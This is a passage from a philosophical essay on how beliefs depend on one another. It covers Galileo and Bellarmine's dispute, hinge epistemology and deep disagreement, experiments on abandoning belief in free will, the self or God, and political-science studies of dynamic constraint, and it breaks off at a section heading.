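According to Vanrie and Van Dyck, Galileo and Bellarmine shared their fundamental standards. Both held that the Bible was true, and both relied on inspired readings of it for some questions, such as whether the stars are alive. They disagreed about which standard should take priority when an inspired reading seemed to conflict with astronomy. Galileo thought nobody should commit the Bible to a claim about nature that observation and reason might one day disprove. Bellarmine thought everyone should follow the Fathers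 on matters of faith, and he counted everything in the Bible, even that Abraham had two sons, as a matter of faith because of who had said it. Each accepted something like the other's rule in general, so the question was whether astronomers could ever prove that the Earth moves. Galileo expected new discoveries to continue until only one model was left. His evidence was the recent progress of astronomy, but Bellarmine doubted how far astronomy could reach.

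Vanrie and Van Dyck conclude that the two procedures were equally rational. They make a good case that Bellarmine was not inventing rules to protect his view. Neither man could defend his rule without relying on it, but that does not show that the rules were equally good. Bellarmine's remark about demonstration also gave them a test that both accepted in principle, although they would have had to agree on what passed it.

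MacFarlane suggests another way to understand the dispute, in which the men share every rule for weighing evidence but start with different probabilities. Suppose the evidence multiplies by 100 the odds that the Earth moves. Someone who started with a probability of 0.5 reaches 0.99, while someone who started with 0.001 reaches only 0.09. Boghossian objects that if people may start with any probabilities, the craziest beliefs can count as justified. He is right that the account is too permissive as a theory of what people ought to believe, but it could still describe how the men came to disagree.

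To apply the deletion test to Bellarmine, we ask whether he would have stopped trusting the Bible if he had lost every ordinary reason for thinking that God inspired it. His letter contains some evidence for each answer. He notes that Solomon, who wrote that the sun rises and goes down, was exceptionally learned in the human sciences, which is an ordinary reason to trust a writer. But he adds that Solomon's wisdom came from God, and he doesn't defend the authority of the Holy Spirit. Boghossian's conclusion may therefore be true of Bellarmine, but Boghossian's arguments don't establish it. The same standard can also be derived for a believer who studied the historical evidence before converting and foundational for one who has trusted the Bible since childhood.

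### Hinges

Wittgenstein thought that some convictions are not the kind of thing we have evidence for. In *On Certainty*, he discussed claims that the English philosopher G.E. Moore said he knew, such as that he had hands and that the Earth had existed long before he was born. Wittgenstein compared these to the hinges on which a door turns. A geologist who uses rock layers to date a fossil takes for granted that the Earth has existed long enough for the layers to form. If she doubted that, she could not use them to date the fossil.

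Wittgenstein remarked that, at the bottom of his convictions, one might almost say that the whole house carries the foundation walls. Nobody proves to a child that the world existed before she was born. She hears about her grandparents, sees old buildings and learns some history, and all of it presupposes a past. None of it is more certain than the past itself, so none of it can prove that the past existed. But she couldn't doubt the past without doubting all of it, and this holds her conviction in place.

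A typical foundational belief, such as a woman's belief that her head hurts, doesn't need other beliefs to hold it in place, and little else depends on it. A hinge, by contrast, is entrenched because many other beliefs depend on it. Hinges may also lack the justification that foundationalists claim for basic beliefs. Coliva (2020), in *In Quest of a Wittgensteinian Hinge Epistemology*, reads Wittgenstein as saying that hinges are neither justified nor unjustified. Moyal-Sharrock, in *Animal in Epistemology*, goes further and denies that they are beliefs with content at all. On her reading, they are unreflective ways of acting that look like beliefs only when a philosopher puts them into words.

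Coliva compares hinges to rules. Geologists use "the Earth has existed for a very long time" as a rule for how to treat their evidence, though it also describes the world. She rejects the philosopher Crispin Wright's view that we are entitled to trust hinges because inquiry is valuable and has to start somewhere. That argument gives us a practical reason to proceed as if hinges were true, but no reason to think that they are. She says that for Wittgenstein, holding some things fast is part of investigation itself, not merely something we do because we lack the time to check everything.

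Pritchard (2021), in *Wittgensteinian Hinge Epistemology and Deep Disagreement*, thinks that all our hinges express a single conviction, the "über hinge commitment", that we are not radically and fundamentally mistaken. A person's other beliefs determine which particular claims it makes certain. Normally I am as sure that I have hands as I am of my eyesight, so looking at them doesn't make me any surer. But a patient waking up in hospital after a serious car accident has good reason to look, because her other beliefs have changed. That she has hands is now an ordinary belief that she can check. Similarly, people in 1949 could take it for granted that nobody had been to the Moon.

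Coliva's account explains why it is so strange to argue for a hinge, and Pritchard's explains how a hinge can change anyway. Pritchard also claims that differences between people's hinges are superficial, because one person's certainty about her name is much like another's certainty about his. This is true of names, which don't conflict, but less convincing for religion. *Wittgenstein and Deep Disagreement*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes a young-earth creationist whose hinge is that the Bible is the most reliable basis for beliefs about humanity and the cosmos. His belief about the Earth's age conflicts with a geologist's.

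### Why a basic standard is hard to defend

Fogelin calls a disagreement deep when it comes from a clash between underlying principles that people normally take for granted when they argue. He thinks argument in such cases is impossible because it needs a shared background. His example is abortion. Two people can agree about when a fetus's heart starts beating, and even that human life is sacred, and still disagree about whether a fetus is a person. Stating the underlying principles openly may not help, because each belongs to a whole system of beliefs and practices.

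Michael Lynch offers a more precise definition, which Melchior (2024) quotes in *The Methodologically Flawed Discussion about Deep Disagreement*. It has four conditions:

1. The two people have the same goal, such as finding out how old the Earth is.
2. They consider different methods the most reliable, and these methods can give incompatible answers.
3. They accept no further standard that would settle the disagreement.
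4. Each standard can be justified only by an argument that relies on it.

Alston studied the fourth condition, which he called epistemic circularity. Suppose someone wants to show that her eyesight is reliable. She lists many occasions on which she seemed to see something, notes that it was there each time, and infers that her eyes are generally reliable. But her only evidence that it was there is that she saw it. She relies on her conclusion in accepting her premises, even though it is not one of them.

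Alston thought that such an argument could still justify its conclusion. If her eyes are reliable, she can be justified in believing what she sees without first proving that they are. Her premises are then justified, and the conclusion follows. He admitted that this would not help anyone who was wondering whether her eyes were reliable. Lynch and Silva imagine Sally, who concludes whenever she seems to see a lake that there is no lake and that she is in a computer simulation. Sally could use her own past judgements to defend her method in the same way.

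The argument is a weak test because it can't fail. If Nadia looked up her 200 claims again in the same books, she would find all 200 confirmed whether the factor was 9 or 2. But a method can produce evidence against itself. A book may contradict itself, and psychologists used experiments to discover that other experiments were unreliable. If a method could have failed a check, passing it gives the method some support, though a consistently wrong method might pass too.

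### When two people disagree about a standard

It helps to find out first whether the disagreement is deep. Melchior proposes dropping the word "deep" because philosophers use it both for disputes about profound subjects and for disputes that reason can't settle. Many standards that look basic are derived. If the creationist says that he trusts the Bible because its prophecies came true, he and the geologist can examine the prophecies, but they will need another approach if he says that nothing could make him doubt it.

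The geologist and the creationist can also reason from each other's standards. Lynch and Silva define giving someone a reason as offering something she would recognise as a reason if she applied her own principles consistently. Galileo did this when he cited Saint Augustine to support caution in interpreting the Bible. The geologist could cite Christians who read Genesis less literally, and the creationist might take them more seriously than further fossil evidence.

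Pritchard recommends an indirect approach, in which the two people start from beliefs they share and try to change the ones around the hinge. The creationist may accept that trees usually add one ring a year, and that matching rings let researchers join the records of living and dead trees. He might then accept a date that is hard to fit with his reading of Genesis. He could reply that trees used to grow two rings a year, but they can both investigate that claim. This approach works only if they share enough other beliefs, and even then he may decide that the Bible outweighs the tree-ring evidence. Double crux also fails here if they can't agree on what would count as a test.

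Lynch has proposed what he calls the method game for people who have to make decisions together. Lagewaard (2021) explains in *Agnostic Response to Deep Disagreement* that the game is modelled on Rawls's original position. The players look for standards of evidence that every reasonable person could commit to. In *Epistemic circularity and epistemic disagreement*, Lynch (2009) argues that they would favour methods that are repeatable, adaptable, public and widespread. Observation meets these criteria much better than private revelation does.

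The game gives people practical reasons to rely on a method together, but it doesn't show that the method leads to the truth. Coliva's objection to Wright applies here too. The creationist could also say that the criteria were chosen to favour science. But he uses public and repeatable methods himself when he buys a car or sees a doctor, so he has some reason to accept them for decisions that affect other people. He and the geologist might agree on how a state school should choose its science textbooks and still disagree about the age of the Earth.

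The philosopher Richard Feldman thinks both sides should often suspend judgement. That is reasonable when neither side's standard is better supported than the other's, but circularity alone doesn't make the two standards equally well supported. The geologist's methods have repeatedly passed checks they could have failed, and she can say so without pretending this will convince someone who doesn't accept the checks.

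## What follows from a changed view of free will, the self or God

Many people expect that anyone who stopped believing in free will, in a lasting self or in God would have to change much else too. In each case the expectation needs a bridging premise, and in each case psychologists have looked for the change and found less of it than some philosophers predicted. There are three ways to explain a missing change:

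- The person never accepted the bridging premise. Her other beliefs did not depend on the one she gave up, so she would keep them however completely she changed her mind.
- She accepts the bridging premise but has not followed it through. She may not have noticed what it implies, or she may accept the conclusion in an argument and go on feeling as she did before.
- Her belief changed too little, or for too short a time, to affect anything else. A larger or more lasting change would have had more effect.

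### Free will and deserved punishment

Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. If it is true, a burglar could not have done anything except break in, given everything that had happened before. Philosophers such as Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso conclude that nobody deserves to suffer for what they have done, and they think we would be better off without retribution. Saul Smilansky fears that if people stopped believing in free will, they would behave much worse.

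The bridging premise about punishment is that a person deserves it only if she could have acted differently in exactly the same circumstances. Compatibilists reject this premise. They think a burglar is free enough to deserve punishment if he chose to break in and nobody forced him, and both conditions can hold even if determinism is true.

Even people who accept the premise would have to give up only the verdicts that rest on desert. Two members of the sentencing panel wanted to punish burglars only to prevent crime, so they could stop believing in free will and still recommend the same sentences. The third thought that burglars deserve three years, so accepting the premise would remove his reason for that sentence. Smilansky's fear depends on a different premise, that people behave well partly because they believe they are free.

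In 2008 the psychologists Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler published evidence that people may behave worse when they doubt free will. In one experiment, some participants read a passage by the biologist Francis Crick arguing against free will, while others read a passage from the same book that did not mention it. In another, participants read and thought about a series of statements, which for some of them argued against free will. In both experiments, the people who read the case against free will believed in it less and were more willing to cheat on a test.

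Other researchers have struggled to reproduce this result. *Many Labs 5* describes a repeat of the Crick experiment with 621 participants, some of whom had an easier text and a more reliable questionnaire. The two groups differed in cheating by only 0.08 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. But their belief in free will differed by only 0.06, so the experiment shows little about whether honesty depends on that belief. Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues ran five studies with a total of 2,499 participants. In the abstract, which MindBlog (2020) reprints, they call their efforts "largely unsuccessful" and conclude that people's belief in free will is harder to change than earlier work implied.

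In 2022 Oliver Genschow, Schooler and five other psychologists combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished, in a meta-analysis. *Do We Have Free Will*, a Nautilus article about an earlier version of the meta-analysis, reports over 26,000 participants. The table gives the average difference, in standard deviations, between people who encountered arguments against free will and people who did not. A positive number means that those who encountered the arguments scored higher.

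| Outcome | Experiments | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in free will | 119 | −0.29 | −0.35 to −0.22 |
| Belief in determinism | 53 | 0.17 | 0.09 to 0.24 |
| Antisocial behaviour | 23 | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.55 |
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 | −0.12 to 0.91 |
| Conformity | 6 | 0.26 | −0.16 to 0.68 |
| Punishment | 9 | −0.15 | −0.36 to 0.07 |

The arguments lowered belief in free will, but not by much. A typical person who had encountered them would rank about 39th from the bottom in strength of that belief among 100 people who had not.

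The effect on antisocial behaviour looks just as large, but it came mainly from small experiments, which researchers are more likely to publish when they find an effect. The average effect was 0.50 in published experiments and 0.15 in unpublished ones, and two standard corrections for this bias each reduced it to zero. The same corrections reduced the effects on cheating, conformity and punishment to zero, though the corrections are not very reliable with so few experiments.

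If people's honesty depended on their belief in free will, we would expect more bad behaviour in the experiments that clearly lowered the belief than in the rest. The effect on antisocial behaviour was 0.30 in those experiments and 0.37 in the rest. This is some evidence against such a dependence, but the belief may have changed too little to show one. Suppose that lowering belief in free will by one standard deviation reduced punishment by 0.3 standard deviations. An average fall in belief of 0.29 would then reduce punishment by only about 0.09. A single experiment would need about 2,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that, and these experiments averaged about 90. The combined result for punishment is as consistent with a fall of 0.09 as with no effect.

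The change also faded quickly. Belief in free will was 0.38 lower when experimenters measured it straight away, but only 0.21 lower when participants did another task first.

### Blaming a particular person

*This Isn’t the Free Will Worth Looking For* (Monroe, Brady and Malle, 2016) suggests that when people blame somebody, they ask whether that person had a choice rather than consult a general belief in free will. The paper tests this in four studies.

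In the first study, 1,080 people online rewrote 15 statements in their own words. One group had statements such as "All behavior is determined by brain activity", and the other had neutral facts about science. When the researchers then asked how far they agreed that they had free will, the first group averaged 67 out of 100 and the second 83. Each participant then either had a chance to steal up to a dollar from another worker, judged how much to blame a worker who had stolen 80 cents, or decided how much to fine that worker. The statements made no significant difference to stealing, blame or fines.

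In the second study, the researchers tested six arguments against free will on 275 people at a public beach in Rhode Island, with two comparison groups. None of the arguments changed how much people blamed a character in a story. Overall, 78 per cent thought it "certainly correct" that the character had free will, and 92 per cent that the character had the capacity to choose, whichever argument they had read.

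The third study compared the general belief in free will with a judgement about whether one person had a choice. After reading statements like those in the first study, 191 students watched a video in which a player ended up with her partner's $10. In one version she chose to take the money, and in the other a die roll decided. Whether she had a choice accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in blame and 16 per cent of the variation in punishment. The statements about free will accounted for about 1 per cent of each, which could be due to chance.

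In the fourth study, 282 people read about an assault by someone whose free will was impaired to some degree. They blamed the attacker less when the impairment was greater, largely because they thought the attacker was less able to choose.

Monroe and colleagues conclude that people ordinarily use "free will" to mean the ability to choose without much constraint. If so, most people are compatibilists in practice and don't accept the bridging premise, so learning that determinism is true would give them no reason to blame anyone less. The results fit this conclusion well but don't prove it. The comparison in the third study was uneven because the die removed the player's choice completely, whereas the statements lowered the students' average belief in free will by only 16 points out of 100. The people on the beach may also have accepted an argument against free will but failed to apply it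 to the person in the story. To find out, the researchers could adapt Bedke's test and ask the people on the beach whether anyone could deserve punishment if determinism were true.

The experiments may have changed people's beliefs too briefly to affect their behavior. Studies of beliefs people already hold avoid this problem, because people may have held them for years. Crone and Levy (2018) measured such beliefs in four studies. People who believed more strongly in free will were no more generous or honest than others, according to Neuroscience News' *Belief in Free Will Unrelated to Moral Behavior*.

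People who believe more strongly in free will tend to favour retribution. Their support for retribution may rest on that belief, but Cory Clark and colleagues argued in 2014 that wanting to punish people leads us to believe in free will. Monroe and Ysidron dispute this in *Not so Motivated After All* (2019), after trying three times to replicate the finding. Genschow and colleagues had professional judges read a text against free will. The judges believed in free will less afterwards, but the text did not affect their judgements. They may have been compatibilists, or thought that the law left them no room to act on their doubts.

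### The self and the fear of death

Parfit (1984) argued in *Reasons and Persons* that there is no lasting self of the kind most of us believe in. A person's survival consists in physical continuity and in psychological connections, such as memories and intentions that she later carries out. There is no deep further fact about whether somebody in the future will be her.

In one argument, Parfit imagines that surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different body. Both resulting people remember his life and have his character. He can't be identical with both, since they are two people, and nothing could make him one rather than the other. Yet his relation to each contains everything he would want from ordinary survival, so dividing would not be as bad as dying. Parfit concludes that what matters is psychological connection and continuity, not identity.

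Derek Parfit came to believe that a person's identity over time consists only in physical and psychological continuity. He wrote that, once he believed this, "my death seems to me less bad", because it would mean only that no later experiences would be connected in certain ways to his present ones. He said that he was reporting psychological effects, and that other people might react differently.

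Whether people who accept Parfit's view of the self should react as he did depends on another premise, that only a deep further fact about identity, beyond physical and psychological continuity, could justify special concern for one's own future. Parfit thought that people could defensibly accept or reject this premise. Someone who rejects it can say that her memories and plans connect her to her future self closely enough to justify fearing an early death. Parfit did insist that it isn't irrational to care less about ourselves in forty years than about ourselves tomorrow, because the connections will be weaker.

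He also expected some feelings to persist despite the argument. He compared himself to a man who looks down from a skyscraper window and is afraid even though he knows he is safe.

Buddhist philosophers make the stronger claim that we fear death because we have the illusion of a lasting self. In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues tested this by comparing Tibetan Buddhist monks and nuns in India with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Indian Hindus and Americans. The monks and nuns had studied the doctrine of no-self for much longer than participants in free will experiments had spent reading Crick.

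In one test, 520 people rated how connected they expected to be to their future selves in a week, a year and five years, on a scale from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). The Americans averaged 79, the Hindus 57, the two groups of lay Buddhists about 50 and the monastics 6. All 60 monastics gave a zero for five years. The table shows four other measures, which the researchers took from overlapping groups of different sizes. Fear of self-annihilation and agreement that a person has an unchanging core self are both on scales from 1 to 7.

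| Group | Agrees there is a core self | Says "no lasting self" helps in facing death | Fear of self-annihilation | Would never give up the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 1.7 | 95% | 5.7 | 72% |
| Lay Tibetans | 3.1 | 45% | 3.0 | Not asked |
| Bhutanese Buddhists | 3.0 | 75% | 3.6 | Not asked |
| Indian Hindus | 5.4 | 67% | 3.3 | 34% |
| Christian Americans | 5.5 (all Americans) | 0% | 3.1 | 26% |
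| Non-religious Americans | 5.5 (all Americans) | 9% | 3.3 | 31% |

The fear scores come from 1,585 people, including 300 monastics, who filled in a questionnaire about dying a year from now. Four of its 31 items measure fear of self-annihilation, such as fear of "the loss and destruction of the self". The monastics scored far higher on these than any other group, though their overall fear of death was about the same as most groups'. Thirty senior Buddhist scholars, answering as a good Buddhist should, averaged only 2.2 on the same four items.

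The researchers put the medicine question to 1,181 people. They asked them to imagine having six months to live and a single dose of medicine that would give them six more. If they did not take the dose, it would go to a stranger with the same disease. The researchers asked whether they would keep the dose if it would give the stranger one month, two months, and so on up to more than five years. Most of the monastics said they would keep it in every case, although Buddhist teachers say that recognizing the self as an illusion makes people more generous.

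Nichols and colleagues consider several explanations for the monastics' answers. A fluke is unlikely, because they recruited monastics in two distant places and the fear scores agree with the answers about medicine. The monastics believed in life after death as much as the other religious groups did, so a lack of hope for an afterlife doesn't explain their fear. They might have kept the medicine because they thought they could do more good than a stranger. They may instead have been more honest than the other groups about what they would do, though the researchers had no particular reason to think so.

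The direction of the scales may also have confused the monastics. On the fear questionnaire, 1 meant "totally correct" and 7 "totally incorrect", and the researchers reversed the answers afterwards. On the questions about a core self, 1 meant "strongly disagree". If the monastics also took 1 to mean disagreement on the fear questionnaire, their true average would be 2.3, almost exactly what the scholars recommended. There is no evidence that they did, and a misread scale would not explain their answers about the medicine, but the possibility is worth ruling out.

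The researchers' explanation is that the monastics reject the self in argument but still feel that they are the person who had their past experiences. Memory keeps that feeling alive within one life. The doctrine may remove only the thought that the same self continues into the next life, in which case death would look like the end of the only self they are really convinced of. This would explain why they were more afraid than other people rather than equally afraid. It also fits a traditional Buddhist distinction between the belief in a self that people learn from religion or philosophy, which philosophical reflection can remove, and the innate sense of self, which only long practice of meditation can remove. None of the monastics in the study were long-term meditators.

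The belief was central to the monastics' religion and they held it firmly, so it is hard to argue that it was too slight or brief to matter. They also had the bridging premise, since 95 per cent said that the absence of a lasting self was a reason not to fear death. The remaining explanation is that they had not followed through on what depended on the belief, and this study is the best evidence for that explanation in any of the three cases. But nobody measured the monastics' fear of death before their training, so the study can't show whether the training made them more afraid or whether people who already feared death were more likely to enter a monastery.

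Parfit's prediction was also narrower than the Buddhist one. In a passage that *So It Goes* quotes, he listed the fear "not of near but of distant death" among the attitudes that rest partly on our beliefs about identity. Death in a year may be near enough that people would still fear it after accepting the argument.

### God and the moral "ought"

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in 1958 that people kept using the moral "ought" after losing the belief that gave it meaning. According to Weltman (2022), in *G. E. M. Anscombe's "Modern Moral Philosophy"*, she connects the two with the premise that "ought" implies some power telling us what to do. Christians believed in a divine law, so for them "you ought not to steal" meant roughly that this law forbade stealing. When later philosophers gave up that belief, she says, "ought" was left with "mere mesmeric force", a phrase quoted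 in a LessWrong review also called *G. E. M. Anscombe's "Modern Moral Philosophy"*.

Similarly, if a driver insisted that everyone must display a paper tax disc, but agreed that the law no longer requires it and that he couldn't name any other rule that does, we would wonder what he meant by "must".

Anscombe thought that unbelievers could still call theft unjust, and that moral philosophers would do better to use words like "unjust". If she is right, someone who stops believing in God should change how they express many of their moral judgements, but they could go on condemning most of the same acts.

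The argument fails for anyone who rejects the premise. Dworkin would say the premise is itself a moral theory about where authority comes from, and a utilitarian can say "you ought to help" means helping would do the most good. *The Moral ‘Ought’*, a reply from 2023, argues that Anscombe gives no good reason to stop talking about moral obligation, and disputes her account of its history. I think the critics are right that she needs to do more to show that only a lawgiver could give "ought" its sense. But the premise may well be true of the beliefs of someone who has always understood wrongness as disobedience to God.

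Surveys don't show how many people think this way. According to The Conversation's *Faith still shapes morals and values*, 44 per cent of Americans in 2019 said that belief in God is necessary "to be moral and have good values". They may have meant only that religion makes people behave better, which could be true even if God did not exist.

*Religious residue* (Van Tongeren, DeWall and colleagues, 2021) reports three studies comparing people who are religious, people who used to be, and people who never were. The first surveyed 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, about 21 per cent of whom had left a religion (Young, 2020, *People who have lost their religion show “residues” of religious past*). Those who had left came between the other two groups when they rated how helpful they were and how much they wanted everyone in a group to do well.

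In the second study, 1,626 people could give part of their payment to Save the Children and offer up to 15 minutes for an extra survey. The currently religious gave the most money, the formerly religious less, and the never religious least. Among those who offered time, the currently religious offered more than both other groups, but the formerly religious did not stand out as they had with money.

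The third study used yearly surveys of 31,604 New Zealanders between 2009 and 2017. In any given year, people were much more likely to leave their religion and keep volunteering than to leave and stop. The study is better evidence than a single survey because it followed the same people over time. Young points out that many people who were never religious also volunteer, so volunteering may be part of how people see themselves whether or not they believe in God. She also suspects that asking about religion at the start of the first two studies may have prompted religious people, and perhaps former believers, to act more generously.

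Moral opinions show a similar pattern. *Religious Identity and Morality* reports three studies, of 312, 957 and 2,071 people, on five moral concerns such as fairness and loyalty. In the first two, currently religious people endorsed these concerns most strongly, formerly religious people less strongly and never religious people least. The researchers describe the results as a mixture of residue and decay.

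When Anscombe described moral attitudes that had outlived their support, her claim was about whether "ought" still makes sense, and counting donations can't test that. The attitudes that remain as residue may also have had independent support all along. A woman who learned at church to help her neighbours may have come to care about them for their own sake. In that case, her belief that she should help them never depended on God, or no longer does.

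A more basic problem with using these studies to measure what depends on belief in God is that they sorted people by whether they identified with a religion rather than by whether they believed in God. The John Templeton Foundation's *Here's How Religion Imprints Us Even When We Walk Away* cites a 2014 Pew Research Center survey in which about half of Americans with no religion were still fairly or absolutely certain that God exists. Some of the people who showed a residue may still have believed in God, in which case we wouldn't expect their other beliefs to change.

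The differences between the groups are hard to interpret for the same reason. People who leave a church may also lose friends, habits and regular requests for help, and any of these losses could reduce their giving even if belief in God was never a reason for it. The deletion test would miss this kind of dependence. People with weaker religious values may also be more likely to leave. A study described in the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *‘Residue effect’* found that new members of a religion cared even more about security than people who had been religious throughout, but the researchers could not tell whether the religion had taught them this or attracted people who already felt that way.

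To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow both people who stop believing in God but keep going to church and people who leave but still believe. *Dimensions of Religiosity, Religious Residue, and the Philanthropy of the Formerly Religious* (2026) makes a start by treating belief, moral values and religious practice as separate influences on how much former members give and volunteer.

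## Experiments that change one belief and measure the others

People who leave a religion often lose friends and habits along with their beliefs, so it is hard to tell which loss changed them. Experimenters can avoid this problem by changing one belief in a randomly chosen group and comparing the group's other beliefs with those of people they left alone. Political scientists have run many of these experiments, because opinions about policy are easy to measure and not too hard to change.

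### Static and dynamic constraint

In 1964 the American political scientist Philip Converse distinguished two ways in which a person's opinions can be connected. Static constraint is how well we can predict a person's other opinions once we know one of them. Dynamic constraint is how much changing one belief causes related beliefs to change. Converse thought that politicians and party activists had far more constrained opinions than ordinary voters, who typically mixed left-wing and right-wing views. He supported this with correlations between survey answers, which measure only static constraint.

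A correlation between two opinions can't show that changing one would change the other. If Hannah takes her opinions on guns and taxes from the same party, and a shooting changes her mind about guns, she has no reason to reconsider taxes. A change can also spread between opinions that don't correlate. Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, imagine a message that raises everyone's support for one policy, which in turn raises their support for another by the same amount. If the two opinions were uncorrelated before the message, they still are afterward, even though the change has spread completely.

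### Articles that changed one opinion

Coppock and Green had people read one of four opinion pieces from the American press, or none. The articles argued against tax subsidies for transport, for a flat tax, against how the government ran veterans' health care, and for less regulation of Wall Street. Everyone then answered 16 questions, four on each topic. If an article about veterans' hospitals convinced readers that governments waste money, it should also have made them more sceptical about subsidised trains.

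The researchers ran the experiment on two online survey panels, MTurk and Lucid, and on an elite group of congressional staff, journalists, political professionals and people in finance. The table gives the average correlations between answers and the articles' average effects in standard deviations.

| Sample | People | Correlation within a topic | Correlation across topics | Effect on the article's topic | Effect on other topics |
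|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk | 3,001 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.004 |
| Elite | 2,181 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Lucid | 2,524 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.25 | −0.02 |

The articles significantly changed answers about their own topic in 39 of 48 comparisons, but answers about other topics in only 9 of 144, where chance alone would produce about 7. Across the three samples, the average effect on other topics was −1.7 per cent of the direct effect, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −8 to 6 per cent. That figure comes from the paper's *Errata*; the paper originally gave 1.4 per cent. A month later the direct effects were smaller but still significant, and the change still had not spread to other topics.

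The elite group had the most static constraint, as Converse would have expected, but their changes of opinion did not detectably spread to their other opinions either. The evidence for this group is weaker because the confidence interval runs from −26 to 26 per cent, so about a quarter of the change could have spread undetected.

The deletion test would predict little spread here. Opinions about trains and veterans' hospitals are mostly verdicts, and few other beliefs depend on them. If somebody persuaded Ruth that schools should go on buying the chicken, she could keep every other belief on her map except S, the premise that schools should not buy what it is wrong to buy. Changing one verdict changes another only if the person revises a premise that supports both. Coppock and Green did not measure whether their readers had lost confidence in government generally. The readers may have kept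 that confidence, or they may have lost it without applying the change to trains.

Other researchers have changed a more general belief directly. Coppock and Green cite experiments by Kyle Peyton that changed how much people trusted the government without changing their views on redistribution. They also cite an exception, in which doorstep conversations about transgender rights changed opinions about gay rights as well.

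### Closer connections

Coppock and Green next tested opinions that were more obviously connected. They asked 1,087 people whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. For half of them, the question mentioned employers "who have deeply held religious convictions". Their support was 0.44 points higher on a seven-point scale, but they were no more likely to favour religious exemptions for officials who issue marriage licences, a ban on same-sex marriage, or prayer in schools. When Coppock and Green repeated the experiment with almost 3,000 people, the results were much the same, except that support for exempting officials fell slightly.

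I doubt this experiment changed a belief. The two groups answered different questions, and a person can consistently think that religious employers should have a right that other employers lack. If reading the longer question did not change her mind, there was no change that could spread to her other beliefs.

The third experiment is a better test. Kris-Stella Trump and Ariel White had shown people a graph of American income inequality whose vertical axis ran either from 0 to 100, which made the rise look small, or over a narrower range, which made it look dramatic. The share of people who believed that inequality had increased was 26 percentage points higher with the dramatic version, and 23 points higher when Coppock and Green repeated the study. In neither study did the dramatic version have a statistically significant effect on belief in the fairness of the economic system, though one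 might expect people who think inequality is growing to think the system less fair. That belief fell by 0.18 standard deviations in the original and 0.07 in the repeat.

These results are less clear evidence against dynamic constraint than Coppock and Green take them to be. Across the two studies combined, belief in the system's fairness fell by 0.10 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from a fall of 0.21 to a rise of 0.01. But the graph changed the minds of only about a quarter of the participants. If the whole effect came from them, their belief in the system's fairness fell by about 0.4 standard deviations, which would be a substantial effect of one belief on another. As with the experiments on free will and punishment, an effect on the second belief could be real but too diluted to detect.

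People can adjust other opinions when somebody points out an inconsistency. In the surveys about employers, between a quarter and a third of people contradicted themselves, for example by saying that they wanted a smaller government with fewer services and then asking for more spending on education. Coppock and Green pointed this out to a random half of them, then asked both halves about five other kinds of spending, on a scale from −1 (cut all five) to 1 (increase all five). Among those who favoured small government, the reminder lowered the average from 0.32 to 0.14 in the original survey and from 0.23 to 0.08 in the repeat. They may just have wanted to avoid a second correction. But Coppock and Green suggest that political elites come to hold consistent opinions in this way, because colleagues and commentators criticise them whenever they are inconsistent.

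### Does it help to mention the connection?

Keskintürk (2025), in *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, proposed that people fail to adjust their other beliefs because searching for inconsistencies takes effort. In the model, a person has two beliefs that ought to match, each with a strength between 0 and 1. If the gap between them is d, she leaves the second belief alone when

λd² < ck,

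where λ is how much inconsistency bothers her, k is the effort of searching, and c is a number up to 1 that falls when something reminds her of the connection. Suppose λ is 1, k is 0.2 and the gap is 0.4. Without a reminder, c is 1, and she does nothing because 0.16 is less than 0.2. A reminder that halves c reduces the effort to 0.1, so she now adjusts the second belief.

To test this, Keskintürk showed 2,414 Americans information about income inequality or about social mobility, the chance of moving up or down the economic ladder. A control group saw neither. Some of those shown information also read that experts think the two topics may be connected. According to *Evaluating Dynamic Constraint in Belief Systems*, the preprint that replaced the original post, the information had large effects on beliefs about its own topic and none on beliefs about the other. Among people who also read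 about the possible connection, the effects on the other topic were in the predicted direction but not significant, and the estimates were very imprecise.

The reminder said only that "some experts" thought inequality and mobility might be linked. A participant could believe that inequality has risen and that hard-working people still get ahead, so she may not have accepted the bridging premise. When Keskintürk showed people their own answers on the two topics, most said the answers were consistent. If they were right, the model would predict no adjustment.

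Keskintürk adds that almost no one who looks for dynamic constraint and fails to find it publishes the result. If so, published experiments may exaggerate how often a change in one belief spreads to others.

A change in one attitude may be more likely to spread to others when people think more about it. Bustos, Paredes and colleagues (2025), in *Extended Persuasion*, asked 213 students to list good or bad things about the Mediterranean diet, then asked for their opinion of overweight people. Students who listed more thoughts showed a stronger link between their attitudes to the diet and to overweight people. This is weak evidence, because whether students listed good or bad things made no significant difference to their opinion of overweight people, however many they listed. In a second study, the researchers had people remember a short or a long number to vary how much they could think about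 a message on coffee. Attitudes to coffee had more influence on attitudes to chocolate when people could think more. The Complexity Science Hub describes a theory that would explain this, in which inconsistency bothers people only to the extent that they attend to it.

### Predicting where a change will spread

Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022) got a more positive result in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, using two experiments with 3,004 and 2,999 Americans. They first measured many political attitudes and used the answers to draw a network, with closely related attitudes near each other. They then recorded in advance which other attitudes they expected to change, and by how much, if they changed one. Later they tried to change some participants' attitudes to terrorism, crime or banking.

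The researchers changed the target attitude, and other attitudes changed too. As they had predicted, attitudes closer to the target typically changed more, and these changes generally accompanied changes in the target. So although correlations can't show that a change will spread, they help predict where it might.

This conflicts less with Coppock and Green's findings than it seems to. Each of their articles changed several answers about its own topic, which a network would place close together, while the topics it didn't affect were further apart. Attitudes that are very close in a network may also be nearly the same attitude. Someone who becomes more worried about crime will probably want more police, but we learn little from that about whether she would revise her views on welfare. The network also describes a whole sample, so it can't distinguish people who hold the same attitude for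 different reasons, as members of the sentencing panel did.

### Whether central attitudes are harder to change

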